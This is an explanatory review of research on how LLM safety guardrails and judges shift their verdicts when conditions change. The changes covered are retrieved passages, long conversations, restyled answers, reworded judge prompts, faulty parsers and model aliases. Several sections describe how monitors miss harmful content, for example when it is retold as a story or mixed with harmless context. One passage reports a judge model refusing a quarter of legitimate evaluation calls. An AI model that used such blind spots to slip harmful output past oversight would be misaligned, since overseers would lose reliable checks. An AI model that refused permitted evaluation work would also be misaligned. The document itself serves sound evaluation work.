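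Output verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, with a range of 5% to 15%. The responses had no trusted labels, so She et al. read 150 of the flips themselves, 30 for each guardrail, and found that 64% were negative. They conclude from this that added context often makes output guardrails miss harmful content they had previously flagged. But they also read 50 flips on responses to safe queries. Of all 200 flips, 127 were negative and only 107 went from "unsafe" to "safe", so at least 20 of the negative flips were false alarms.

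The study reports no repeat baseline, so some of the flips may be noise. All the guardrails ran at temperature 0, but Yagubyan's judges were not fully consistent even at that setting. Noise can't explain the direction of the input flips, though. If two runs of the same configuration disagree, each is equally likely to be correct, so noise alone would produce about as many positive flips as negative ones.

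The researchers varied the number of passages from one to ten and found that a single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. This suggests that the main cause was not guardrails losing track of the query in a long prompt. GPT-oss-20B, the least steady output guardrail, flipped 12.4% of its verdicts with one passage and 15.5% with eight. For the other output guardrails, extra passages raised the flip rate by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

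However, a developer who tracks only the flip rate can miss a change in the direction of the flips. Llama Guard 3 flipped about as many input verdicts with ten passages as with one, but the negative share of its flips rose from 50% to 75%. Its new misses and new catches almost cancelled out with one passage, but not with ten.

The topic of the passages mattered less than one might expect. Replacing the retrieved passages with random ones made three input guardrails flip less often and two flip more often. Four of the five output guardrails flipped less often, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Using a different search method also lowered most flip rates, but the general pattern stayed the same.

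Adding passages flipped about 14% of input guardrails' verdicts on 1,569 harmless queries that superficially resemble harmful ones. Only 33% of these flips made a correct verdict wrong, and the false positive rate fell overall. The passages pushed verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the query was safe, much as a higher threshold would. She et al. suggest that guardrails may associate informational text with safe content, or that they default to "safe" when the input is more complex. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

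A guardrail that was steady on inputs was not always steady on outputs. Llama Guard 4's judgments flipped most often on inputs but least often of the three Llama Guards on outputs. GPT-oss-20B was the second steadiest guardrail on inputs but the least steady on outputs. A developer who has tested a guardrail on users' requests therefore still has to test it on the chatbot's answers.

The researchers tried two general remedies. The first was to let the GPT-oss models reason for longer. GPT-oss-20B then ran out of tokens before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases, and GPT-oss-120B's flip rate fell by only about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 points on outputs. The second was a prompt telling the guardrail to ignore retrieved documents. This lowered the flip rate for three of the five input guardrails and all five output guardrails, but it raised the negative share of flips for four of the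 five input guardrails.

Neither remedy removes the passages from the rendered input. If the passages shift how a guardrail classifies the text as a whole, and don't merely obscure which part it should judge, an instruction to ignore them would help only a little. A developer can avoid the problem more directly by sending the guardrail the plain query, as in the original validation, but the guardrail then can't detect harm that depends on the documents.

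### Longer conversations

Conversations also get longer when a developer gives a chatbot more memory or lets an agent work for longer. Chen and colleagues found that guardrails miss more harmful passages when these are mixed with more harmless text, but such averages can hide large differences between evaluators. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were almost perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop.

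An evaluator's performance can also depend on whether conversations are synthetic or written by people. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports results as AUROC, the probability that an evaluator gives a random bad item a worse score than a random good one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On synthetic multi-turn conversations, a small version of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, another guardrail, both scored close to 1. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. A team that validates only on synthetic conversations could choose Llama Guard 3 and might not discover this weakness until deployment.

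### Changes of style

A new system prompt can change an answer's style without changing its content, for example by asking the chatbot to sound warmer or use lists. Eiras and colleagues tested this kind of change on the 100 responses they had used to compare four safety judges. A language model, Mistral Nemo, rewrote each response as a bulleted list, in a formal news tone and as a story, instructed to keep the same meaning, keywords and information. People then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the original ones for 100% of the lists, 99% of the news texts and 100% of the stories, so the correct verdicts had hardly changed.

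The table shows the results for the HarmBench judge. The last two columns are calculated for a set in which half the responses are harmful. The final column applies the correction formula with the error rates from the original style.

| Style | FNR | FPR | Share flagged | Corrected with the original rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | 0.22 | 55% | 50% |
| Bullet points | 0.14 | 0.16 | 51% | 44% |
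| News | 0.24 | 0.20 | 48% | 39% |
| Story | 0.36 | 0.14 | 39% | 26% |

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers to a fixed set of dangerous prompts are harmful, and the company then adopts a system prompt that asks for a narrative tone. The harmful share stays at 50%, but the share the judge flags falls from 0.88 × 50% + 0.22 × 50% = 55% to 0.64 × 50% + 0.14 × 50% = 39%. If the company corrects the new figure with the judge's old error rates, it gets (0.39 − 0.22) / 0.66, or about 26%, and would conclude that the new prompt had cut harmful answers by almost half. With the error rates for stories, the formula gives (0.39 − 0.14) / 0.50, which is the true 50%.

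The same mistake would be easier to notice at a lower harm rate. If 10% of the answers were harmful, the judge would flag 19% of the stories, and the correction with the old rates would give −4.5%. The company could mistake 26% for good news, but it would know from an impossible negative rate that its error rates are out of date.

The correction can also fail when the judge improves. On bullet points, three of the judges each gained one percentage point in accuracy, and the HarmBench judge rose from 83% to 85%. Because the HarmBench judge now gave fewer false alarms, a correction based on the old rates subtracts too many, and the corrected figure drops to 44%.

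Of the 50 harmful responses behind these figures, the HarmBench judge missed 6 in the original style and 18 as stories. The increase is probably not due to chance. Even in the least favourable case, where the judge caught all six earlier misses and newly missed 18 others, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. WildGuard's rise from one miss to six is weaker evidence. ShieldGemma missed 25 harmful responses in the original style and 35 as stories. LLaMA Guard, however, missed one fewer as stories and wrongly flagged three more of the 50 harmless responses. A developer therefore could not have known even the direction of the error without a test.

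The judges in this experiment are also old. HarmBench's is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and the other three date from 2024. Newer judges seem to handle style better on average. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 choose the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error. They counted a judge as robust to style only if it chose correctly both before and after a formal rewrite, and tested robustness to length by padding the worse answer to about twice its length. Most of the judges scored above 90% on most of the study's eight measures.

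On 245 harder items the judges differed far more, with the best and worst 74 points apart on robustness to length. Li and colleagues selected these items because at least one of the seven judges had got them wrong, which exaggerates the weaknesses. The judges were also comparing answers, not detecting harm. The study is a reason to expect less trouble from a strong recent judge, but its error rates can't be applied to a safety evaluator.

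Specialized guardrails can react to much smaller changes than retelling the text as a story. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a guardrail that gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. If a new chatbot model mostly used the second wording, this guardrail would count its refusals as harmful answers.

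They then tested six guardrails from three families on machine-written paraphrases. Among responses that a guardrail had confidently scored as unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that it scored as safe. Among those it had confidently scored as safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it scored as unsafe. These rates overstate how often a single rewording changes the verdict, because a response counts if any one of its paraphrases does so. A small language model checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, but it may have missed some that didn't.

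Pinneri and Louizos cut the average flip rate by 45% to 81%, depending on the guardrail, by training the guardrails to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. The improvement carried over only partly to styles absent from the training, such as legal prose and pirate talk. For the larger LLaMA Guard, flips among confidently unsafe responses fell from 58% to 37% in these styles, but flips among confidently safe ones rose from 6% to 10%. A guardrail trained for consistency therefore still needs to be tested on the style it will receive.

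### A new model under test

Replacing the chatbot's model changes the length, tone and layout of its answers, how it refuses, and the kinds of mistakes it makes. Fiedler's test showed that this can distort a comparison of accuracy, because the same judge separated right from wrong answers much better for one model than for another. In the experiment with retrieved passages, the flip rate also depended on which model wrote the response. Responses from Google's Gemma 7B produced the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 and the most in GPT-oss-20B. No model's answers were easy for every evaluator to judge, so a developer can't assume that a result for one pair of evaluator and model applies to another.

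The largest human-labelled study of this question, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), concerns jailbreak tests. It examined three ways in which the data in such tests can differ from the data used to validate safety judges: the method used to elicit harmful answers, the model under test, and the type of harm. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods that ranged from simply asking to automated searches for prompts that overcome a refusal. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. When the researchers checked 90 labelling assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels. They then compared the labels with the verdicts of four safety judges, including HarmBench's and Llama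 Guard 3.

For the main comparison, the researchers drew 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for each combination of model and method, so guessing would be right half the time. Many results were close to 50%. When the researchers simply asked for harmful content, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The prompts and the judge were the same, so the difference came from the answers. If the responses were spread evenly, each combination would contain about 137, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of about eight points. The 13-point gap is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

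A different threshold would not have helped much, because the AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, depending on the method. Adding judges would not have solved the problem either. On several types of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong, so a developer can't use agreement between evaluators as a substitute for human labels.

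Schwinn and colleagues conclude that safety judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip in jailbreak tests, but their figures apply only to responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. People labelled only those responses because labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget, and this excluded the easy cases. Suppose 90% of all responses are plain refusals, which a judge labels correctly 99% of the time, and the other 10% are difficult ones, which it labels correctly 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 94.6%, so a judge can do very well in an ordinary validation and almost no better than chance on the responses in this study.

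The labels may also account for some of the disagreement. The labellers counted a response as harmful if the model showed an intent to comply, even when the information was wrong or useless. A judge with a stricter definition of harm would disagree with some of their labels on every kind of input. The HarmBench judge also did badly when the researchers made their requests directly, so its errors can't all come from the methods that try to overcome refusals.

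Even so, the difficult responses determine the result of a jailbreak test, because the test counts the answers that a judge flags. When the researchers multiplied each method's reported success rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful, the ranking changed. In one comparison, the method that had ranked as most effective became the least effective. That method tries a very large number of prompts, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly flag a harmless answer. A company that compares its old and new chatbots in such a test needs human labels for a sample of flagged answers from each, or it may mistake a difference in the judge's errors for a difference in safety.

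### When context should change the verdict

She and her colleagues call a guardrail robust only if its verdict is the same with and without the documents. That definition makes sense for harmless encyclopedia passages, but other context can rightly change a verdict. Suppose a user uploads a document that describes three methods and asks which works best, and the chatbot replies, "The second one." The reply is harmless if the document is about removing stains and harmful if it is about making poison. An evaluator that receives only the reply can't distinguish between these cases.

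People's judgments depend on context too. *CASE-Bench*, a benchmark on safety judgments in context, found that context had a highly significant effect on what human annotators considered safe. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries with one context that makes it safe and one that makes it unsafe, and about 21 people judged each combination. Some developers add context to their evaluators for this reason. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a safeguard for Anthropic's models that judges each response within the full conversation. This fixes weaknesses in an earlier version, which judged outputs in isolation.

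An evaluator can also make too little use of context. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama Guard 4. One of their datasets contains 194 prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, written so that nobody could judge them without knowing the new terms. When the judges received a short explanation of the term, their average F1 score (which combines the share of bad items found with the share of flags that are right) rose by 0.06, or about 10%. One judge gained 0.09, while another did slightly worse.

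Alloula and colleagues also gave the judges explanations that belonged to other prompts, and this caused no notable drop in F1. This does not necessarily contradict the results with Wikipedia passages, because the explanations were only a few sentences long, whereas each query in the earlier study came with five passages of at least 1,000 characters. The studies also used different measures, and F1, like any average, can hide flips. The result is still encouraging for developers who add a short, clearly separated note to a judge's input.

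To check whether a flip was justified, a developer can have people relabel the item with the added text included and the old label hidden. Eiras and colleagues used this method to establish that their restyled responses deserved the same verdicts as the originals. If the evaluator's verdict changes but the human label doesn't, the added text or new style has wrongly affected the evaluator. An evaluator can also fail by keeping its verdict when the human label changes. The flip rate doesn't include these failures, so an evaluator that disregarded all context would have a perfect flip rate of zero.

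Before paying for new labels, a developer can test the evaluator by adding unrelated text. If random documents change about as many verdicts as relevant ones do, the information in the documents is probably not causing the changes. The reverse test checks whether the verdict changes when it should. It uses pairs like those in *CASE-Bench*, where the same query is safe in one context and unsafe in the other. An evaluator that gives the same verdict for both must be wrong about one of them.

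Some items have no clear answer even for people. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes that a judge's unstable verdicts should be concentrated on these ambiguous cases. If 11 of 21 people who see the added context consider a response harmful, the developer can learn little about the evaluator from a flipped verdict. If all 21 consider it harmful, a flip to "safe" is an error, and the developer should look for its cause in the added text.

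## Changes to the judge's prompt, answer parser and model version

Developers also change the evaluator itself. They tidy the judge's prompt, ask for its verdict in a new format or switch to a newer model, and any of these changes can alter its verdicts on unchanged text.

### Rewording the instruction

To measure how much wording alone matters, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 LLM judges a set of 880 items under pairs of instructions meant to ask for the same decision. The items came from collections that people had already labelled. Depending on the task, a judge decided whether a statement was true, rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant of two passages, or picked the better of two responses. One pair of instructions for the factuality task reads:

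- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

A developer might replace one with the other and not think the edit worth recording.

Each judge received each item twice under each wording. Some verdicts would differ even without the rewording, so the researchers subtracted the repeat baseline:

**ΔJSS = agreement across two wordings − agreement with itself on the same wording**

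The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which two verdicts match. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same coherence rating to 99.8% of the summaries when the instruction was repeated and to 79.2% when it was reworded. The difference, ΔJSS, was −0.206, so rewording changed about 21 more ratings per 100 than repetition did.

The subtraction can understate the effect of a wording change when the judge is noisy. Suppose a judge answers YES to an item in 90% of runs under one wording and in 60% under the other. Two runs under different wordings agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Two runs under the same wording agree with probability 0.82 for the first wording and 0.52 for the second, an average of 0.67. ΔJSS is then −0.09, even though the wording changed the chance of a YES by 30 percentage points. If a judge always gave the same verdict under the same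 wording, and the new wording changed its verdict on 30% of items, ΔJSS would be −0.30.

A ΔJSS near zero is therefore weak evidence of stability when a judge often contradicts itself. One DeepSeek model repeated its own coherence rating only 63.0% of the time and matched it across wordings 62.8% of the time, so its ΔJSS of −0.002 makes it look almost perfectly stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task from their averages because the judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

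The table shows the average loss of agreement (ΔJSS without the minus sign) and the gap between the most and least affected judges. The last column gives the number of judges that met the researchers' minimum accuracy.

| Task | Average loss | Gap between judges | Judges accurate enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.181 | 0.270 | 6 of 25 |
| Factuality | 0.057 | 0.128 | 21 of 25 |
| Preference | 0.045 | 0.131 | 24 of 25 |
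| Relevance | 0.034 | 0.122 | 25 of 25 |

Seven of the 25 judges come from one company, Alibaba. Models from the same company often share training data and methods, so seven similar results are weaker evidence than seven independent ones. The researchers allowed for this by clustering the judges by vendor, then tested whether each task's loss of agreement exceeded 0.02, the smallest difference they considered important in practice. Only the losses on coherence and factuality did. Rewording also reduced agreement on the other two tasks, but the researchers didn't show that those losses are large enough to matter. They chose the 0.02 threshold by judgment, after seeing the first judge's results.

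The judges differed widely. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332. Model size did not reliably predict stability. Among three Qwen3 models, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 0.004 on relevance, while the 8-billion model lost 0.032 and the 32-billion model lost 0.036.

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Developers who report average ratings should therefore expect a larger effect than those who only check whether a summary scores at least 4. However, a yes-or-no answer can hide a change. If rewording lowers a judge's probability of answering YES from 95% to 55%, most single runs will still return YES, although the verdict has become much less consistent.

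ΔJSS measures stability, not accuracy. A judge that gives the same wrong answer under both wordings gets a perfect score, so a small loss can't replace measuring the true and false positive rates. The minimum accuracy for coherence was only 40% exact agreement with the human rating, and a judge that always answered "4" would have reached 34.8%.

The study included no OpenAI models and only English prompts. The researchers used a program to check that both instructions in a pair requested the same set of answers and gave them the same meaning, but they didn't have people confirm that the instructions ask for the same judgment. Some flips may therefore reflect a real difference between, say, "factually correct" and "accurate".

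### Errors in the first version of JudgeSense

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after reviewers criticised it. A company could easily repeat its faults when testing its own judge. The correct answer came first in every comparison, so a judge that always chose the first answer looked both accurate and perfectly stable. One factuality instruction asked whether a response contained errors, so the correct answer for an accurate response was NO, but the scoring program still counted YES as accurate. A judge that answered this question correctly, and also correctly answered whether the response was accurate, was therefore scored as inconsistent. The researchers recognised that the test was at fault because the apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every judge.

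The first version also had only 75 items, which the researchers had written into the program's code but described as coming from benchmarks. They tested three judges, all from one vendor, and concluded that the task affects stability more than the choice of judge does. With 25 judges, task and judge mattered about equally, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

New faults appeared when the researchers rebuilt the benchmark. True and false statements alternated, and the program assigned wordings in step with that pattern, so the wording gave away the answer. Their existing checks missed this. They found it by testing how well a program could score without understanding the task, for example by always choosing the first answer or the longer one. In the released version, these two shortcuts score about 50%, the same as guessing. A developer can run such a test in minutes, before spending money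 on judge calls.

### Noise, wording and the quality of decisions

Yagubyan, who ran the repeat tests described in the first section, also compared two prompt templates by running two OpenAI judges 20 times on each of ten questions under each template. The majority verdict differed between templates for 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. Noise probably explains only about one of these, since Yagubyan estimates that the majority of 20 runs differs from the majority of 50 runs about 3% of the time. But the second template also added step-by-step instructions, so the result doesn't show the effect of wording alone. Twenty pairs with closely matched answers are also too few to estimate how often verdicts would change in ordinary use.

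Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, collected more than a million judgments from six judges to separate the effects of wording, answer order and random variation. When each prompt runs only a few times, random differences between runs can look like effects of wording. In one comparison with four runs per prompt and answer order, the uncorrected measure of sensitivity to wording was higher for Qwen3.6 (0.025) than for Gemma 3 (0.019). After the researchers corrected for noise, it was lower for Qwen3.6 (0.005) than for Gemma 3 (0.018).

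They also tested the common advice to run judges at temperature 0. Qwen3.6-27B compared pairs of answers for 40 items under 48 wordings. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0, the probability that two identical calls gave different verdicts fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the corrected measure of wording dependence rose from 0.011 to 0.054. That measure also rose for a newer Gemma model, though by less.

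For example, suppose a judge at temperature 1 prefers answer A in 62% of runs under one wording and in 38% under another. Lowering the temperature strengthens whichever preference the judge already has. At 0.2 the figures become about 92% and 8%, and at 0 the judge always picks A under the first wording and B under the second. A developer who reruns only one of these prompts at temperature 0 will get the same verdict every time and won't learn that it depends on the wording.

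Greater consistency doesn't always lead to better decisions either. Feng and colleagues combined four votes on each item, two for each order of the answers. Qwen's votes split two against two more often at temperature 0, which can happen when a judge favours whichever answer comes first. Switching only the tie rule between making no decision and flipping a coin shifted the estimated effect of the lower temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points. The rule for combining verdicts is therefore part of the configuration, and validating single verdicts doesn't cover it.

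### Prompt sensitivity and rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from how those studies scored answers. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. They scored most of the results both with the customary automatic rules and with an LLM judge that received the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points under the rules and 0.5 under the judge.

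Rules can fail when a model phrases a correct answer in a way the rule doesn't recognise. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), text patterns failed to extract an answer from between 0% and almost 99% of models' replies, depending on the model and benchmark. Better rules can solve much of this problem. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and it ranked the models about as consistently across templates as the LLM judge did.

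This weakens the case that modern models are fragile in general, but Hua and colleagues varied only the prompt of the model under test, not the judge's instruction. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that an LLM judge may well absorb the variation in a model's answers, so how much variation the judge adds is still an open question. The judge's task in Hua and colleagues' study was also easier than that of many evaluators, because it only involved matching an answer to a known correct one.

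*JudgeSense* counted unreadable replies as disagreements, so rigid parsing could still have inflated its results. But parsing can't explain most of the loss on coherence and factuality, the two tasks with the strongest evidence. On coherence, no judge gave more than 0.8% unreadable replies, and on factuality, 22 of the 25 judges gave 1% or fewer. On relevance and preference, where the losses were smaller, several judges gave between 5% and 11% unreadable replies, so parsing may account for part of the loss.

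Hua and colleagues also had people label answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. As with error rates, the average can stay stable while many individual answers change.

### Rewording and redefinition

If an edit to the judge's prompt changes what counts as harmful or good, a change in verdicts can be correct. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* compares this kind of edit with rewording. LLM judges decided whether records of AI agents' actions complied with a written safety policy. To test rewording, the researchers paraphrased the policy, restructured its sentences, or moved its exceptions to the front. Three people checked each rewrite for changes in meaning, including changes in strictness and scope. To test a change in standards, the researchers replaced a strict policy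 with a lenient one that covered the same risks.

In the table, the figures for equivalent rewrites and moved exceptions are flips beyond the judge's own noise. The last column gives all flips.

| Judge | Disagreement with itself | Equivalent rewrites | Exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
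| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Of the 516 verdicts that flipped when the strict policy was replaced with the lenient one, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should, so the judges did take the policy's meaning into account. This change in strictness flipped several times as many verdicts as the edits that kept the meaning the same. The figures therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless edits with comparable strength. When the meaning stayed the same, the strongest judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no flips beyond its own noise.

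Moving the exceptions to the front, an edit that a lawyer would consider neutral, flipped 6% to 9% of verdicts beyond noise for three of the smaller judges. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, including noise. A team could cause such flips by adding a version number to the prompt for record-keeping.

A judge that is stable under one policy may not be stable under another. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by equivalent rewrites of the main policy, but the most affected when the researchers used a second policy with a different structure.

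Some redefinitions look like rewording. Li wrote a harsher version of a scoring prompt to imitate a judge that had changed. Both versions used the same 0 to 4 scale and output format, but the original described the judge as "a strict evaluator", while the harsher one described it as "an exacting, skeptical evaluator" and added a strict rule for breaking ties. A colleague skimming the edit might think it only changed the tone, although it was meant to lower the scores.

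Changing the scale also changes what a score means. If a company moves from a 1–5 scale to a 1–10 scale but keeps its pass mark at 4, it will pass answers that the judge scores below the midpoint. A parser that reads only the first digit would record a 10 as a 1.

The meaning and order of the labels need the same care. If the old prompt asked "Is this answer safe?" and the new one asks "Is this answer harmful?", a parser that still takes YES to mean safe will reverse every verdict. When a judge chooses between two answers, a new template may also list them in a different order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that swapping the two answers changed 14.7% of the verdicts of one recent judge, MiniMax-M2.7.

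Adding or replacing examples in the prompt can shift the boundary between labels, because the judge may treat them as typical cases. A fraud judge whose only examples are fake bank messages may become less likely to flag a fake charity appeal. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, adding examples also made verdicts depend more on the order of the answers.

The old human labels still apply if the prompt has only been reworded, but people have to relabel the items if its meaning has changed, as they do after any change of policy.

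### One set of outputs, three scores

A new judge prompt can change scores substantially. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a small study presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhu had an OpenAI judge score the same eight saved outputs from Google's Gemini under three versions of the judge's prompt. The average score out of 10 was 0.0 under the original version, 8.0 under the next and 10.0 under the last. All eight outputs failed a check for the required three-section structure under the original prompt, and none failed under the other two. Because the outputs did not change, the whole difference came from the evaluator.

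The study also changed the prompt given to the models that wrote the outputs. When the prompt stated the required structure less explicitly, 34 of 48 outputs broke it, up from 8, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. A dashboard would show a large drop in quality here and a large rise in the other case, but only the drop reflects a change in the outputs.

Chance can't explain a change from eight failures to none, but a test of eight outputs with one judge can't show how common such jumps are. An average of 10 out of 10 means that every output received full marks, which suggests that changing the prompt's wording also changed the standard the judge applied. Zhu recommends keeping the judge's prompt version fixed and not pooling scores from different versions.

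### Verdicts the parser cannot read

A faulty answer parser can record the wrong verdict even when the judge returns the right one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a parser that searched each of the judge's replies for "CORRECT" before searching for "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the parser recorded every negative verdict as a positive one. Of 200 answers by a very small model, it recorded 190 as correct, 10 as retracted and none as incorrect. The researchers noticed the fault because they had already read wrong answers in the data and knew that the number of incorrect answers could not be zero.

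More often, the parser finds no verdict. If a developer asks for a longer explanation, the reply may reach the token limit before the verdict. A new model may also wrap its verdict in formatting that the old model didn't use. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested whether 37 models could return a verdict as JSON, a standard format for structured data, and only 30 did well enough to continue to the next stage. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) studied nine model configurations and found that the most common fault was extra formatting around the data. This formatting often hid a second fault, so removing it would not always have made the output valid.

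Modern judges with a strict output format can produce valid replies very reliably. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), at least 99.99% of a judge's 486,620 replies were valid JSON. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that one judge's verdicts were unreadable about 24% of the time when it replied in plain text, while another judge had almost no failures. When the researchers forced the output into a fixed structure, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. They traced the earlier failures to a fault in their method of generating replies, not to the judge's usual style.

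Pipelines differ in how they handle an unreadable reply. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a pipeline that labels the reply "unknown" and scores it zero, the same as a failure. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) treats it as missing. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) parses answers from the models under test. It sends unreadable answers to another model, excludes those that remain unclear, and reports how many it excluded.

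The choice can matter more than the change that caused the failures. Suppose the evaluator from the first section, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, judges a set of outputs of which 10% are harmful. After a format change, the parser fails on a random 24% of the evaluator's replies.

| Rule for unreadable replies | Share flagged | Corrected with the old rates |
|---|---|---|
| Count as harmless | 10.3% | 6.2% |
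| Count as harmful | 34.3% | 34.4% |
| Leave out | 13.5% | 10.0% |

Leaving the replies out gives the right answer here only because the failures are random. If the judge instead wrote longer explanations for harmful outputs, the parser might fail on half of those and on a fifth of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 harmful and 720 harmless ones would remain. The evaluator would flag 45 and 36 of them, or 10.5% in total, and the corrected estimate would be 6.5%, although the true rate is 10%. Reporting the number of unreadable replies reveals a problem, but a developer has to read a sample of them to find out which kinds of output are missing.

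*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* gives a range for Gemini 3 Flash's excess flip rate because the model returned invalid JSON for 153 pairs of equivalent policies. The rate was 7.6% without those pairs and 26.6% if every one counted as a flip.

Refusals should be counted separately from format errors. When Bellibatlu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare medical passages, the provider reported a refusal in 24.9% of 1,000 calls, and another 16.8% returned unreadable replies. Combining the two would give a format error rate of 41.7%, but the rate among calls the model did not refuse was 22.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the same prompts. A developer can fix a format error by changing the parser, but a refusal contains no verdict to extract, and refusals are more likely on the sensitive subjects that a safety evaluator has to cover.

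The way a program handles unreadable verdicts can also create an apparent improvement. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. When a very small Qwen3 model debated much stronger models, the final decisions were 29 to 32 percentage points more accurate than those from the opening round. But the program recorded an unreadable opening verdict as "A" and replaced later unreadable verdicts with the previous one. It didn't save the raw replies or the number of failures, so the researchers can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

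Changing a judge's token limit can change how the pipeline reads verdicts, even if the parser stays the same. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026) tries six patterns in turn, starting with a verdict in a marked box and ending with the last mention of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. It mostly uses the looser patterns when judges can write only 10 tokens, but mostly finds the box when the limit is 8,192.

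It matters little whether a parser or an LLM judge reads replies that contain a clear verdict. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) compared a parser with LLM judges that read models' full analyses of whether code was vulnerable. When an analysis ended with a verdict line, two of the three judges typically agreed with that line 99.9% of the time and the third 96.8%. For three output formats that the parser could not read, switching to a judge or a more tolerant parser changed the score by 0.03 to 0.10.

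A new output format doesn't necessarily change the judge's decision. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) had eight models approve or deny requests in JSON or free text. The format made almost no difference to how much emotional details swayed their decisions. The parser recovered a decision from every free-text reply but from only 96% of the JSON replies, so a stricter format isn't always easier to parse.

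### Model names, settings and serving

A pipeline's code can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Many providers offer an alias, a name such as "latest" that points to whichever version is current. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe all their judges as fixed versions, but two of the names they list, both for Mistral models, end in "latest". If Mistral points those names to newer models, the same code will test different judges. The researchers had this problem when they ran Claude models through an agent harness, software that lets a model work as an agent. The harness mapped the names "Sonnet" and "Opus" to a later generation than the one they had tested, so they could not compare the results.

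Choosing a dated version prevents this kind of switch only for a time, because providers eventually retire old versions (*The Model Drift Guide*). *PRISM* (2026), which deals with chatbots in companies, names undisclosed changes to the software that runs the model as another cause of shifting behaviour, and a dated version doesn't prevent those. Bellibatlu and colleagues saved the model name that the provider returned with each call, which would reveal a new name but not a change made under the old one. Finding those changes takes regular tests on fixed items.

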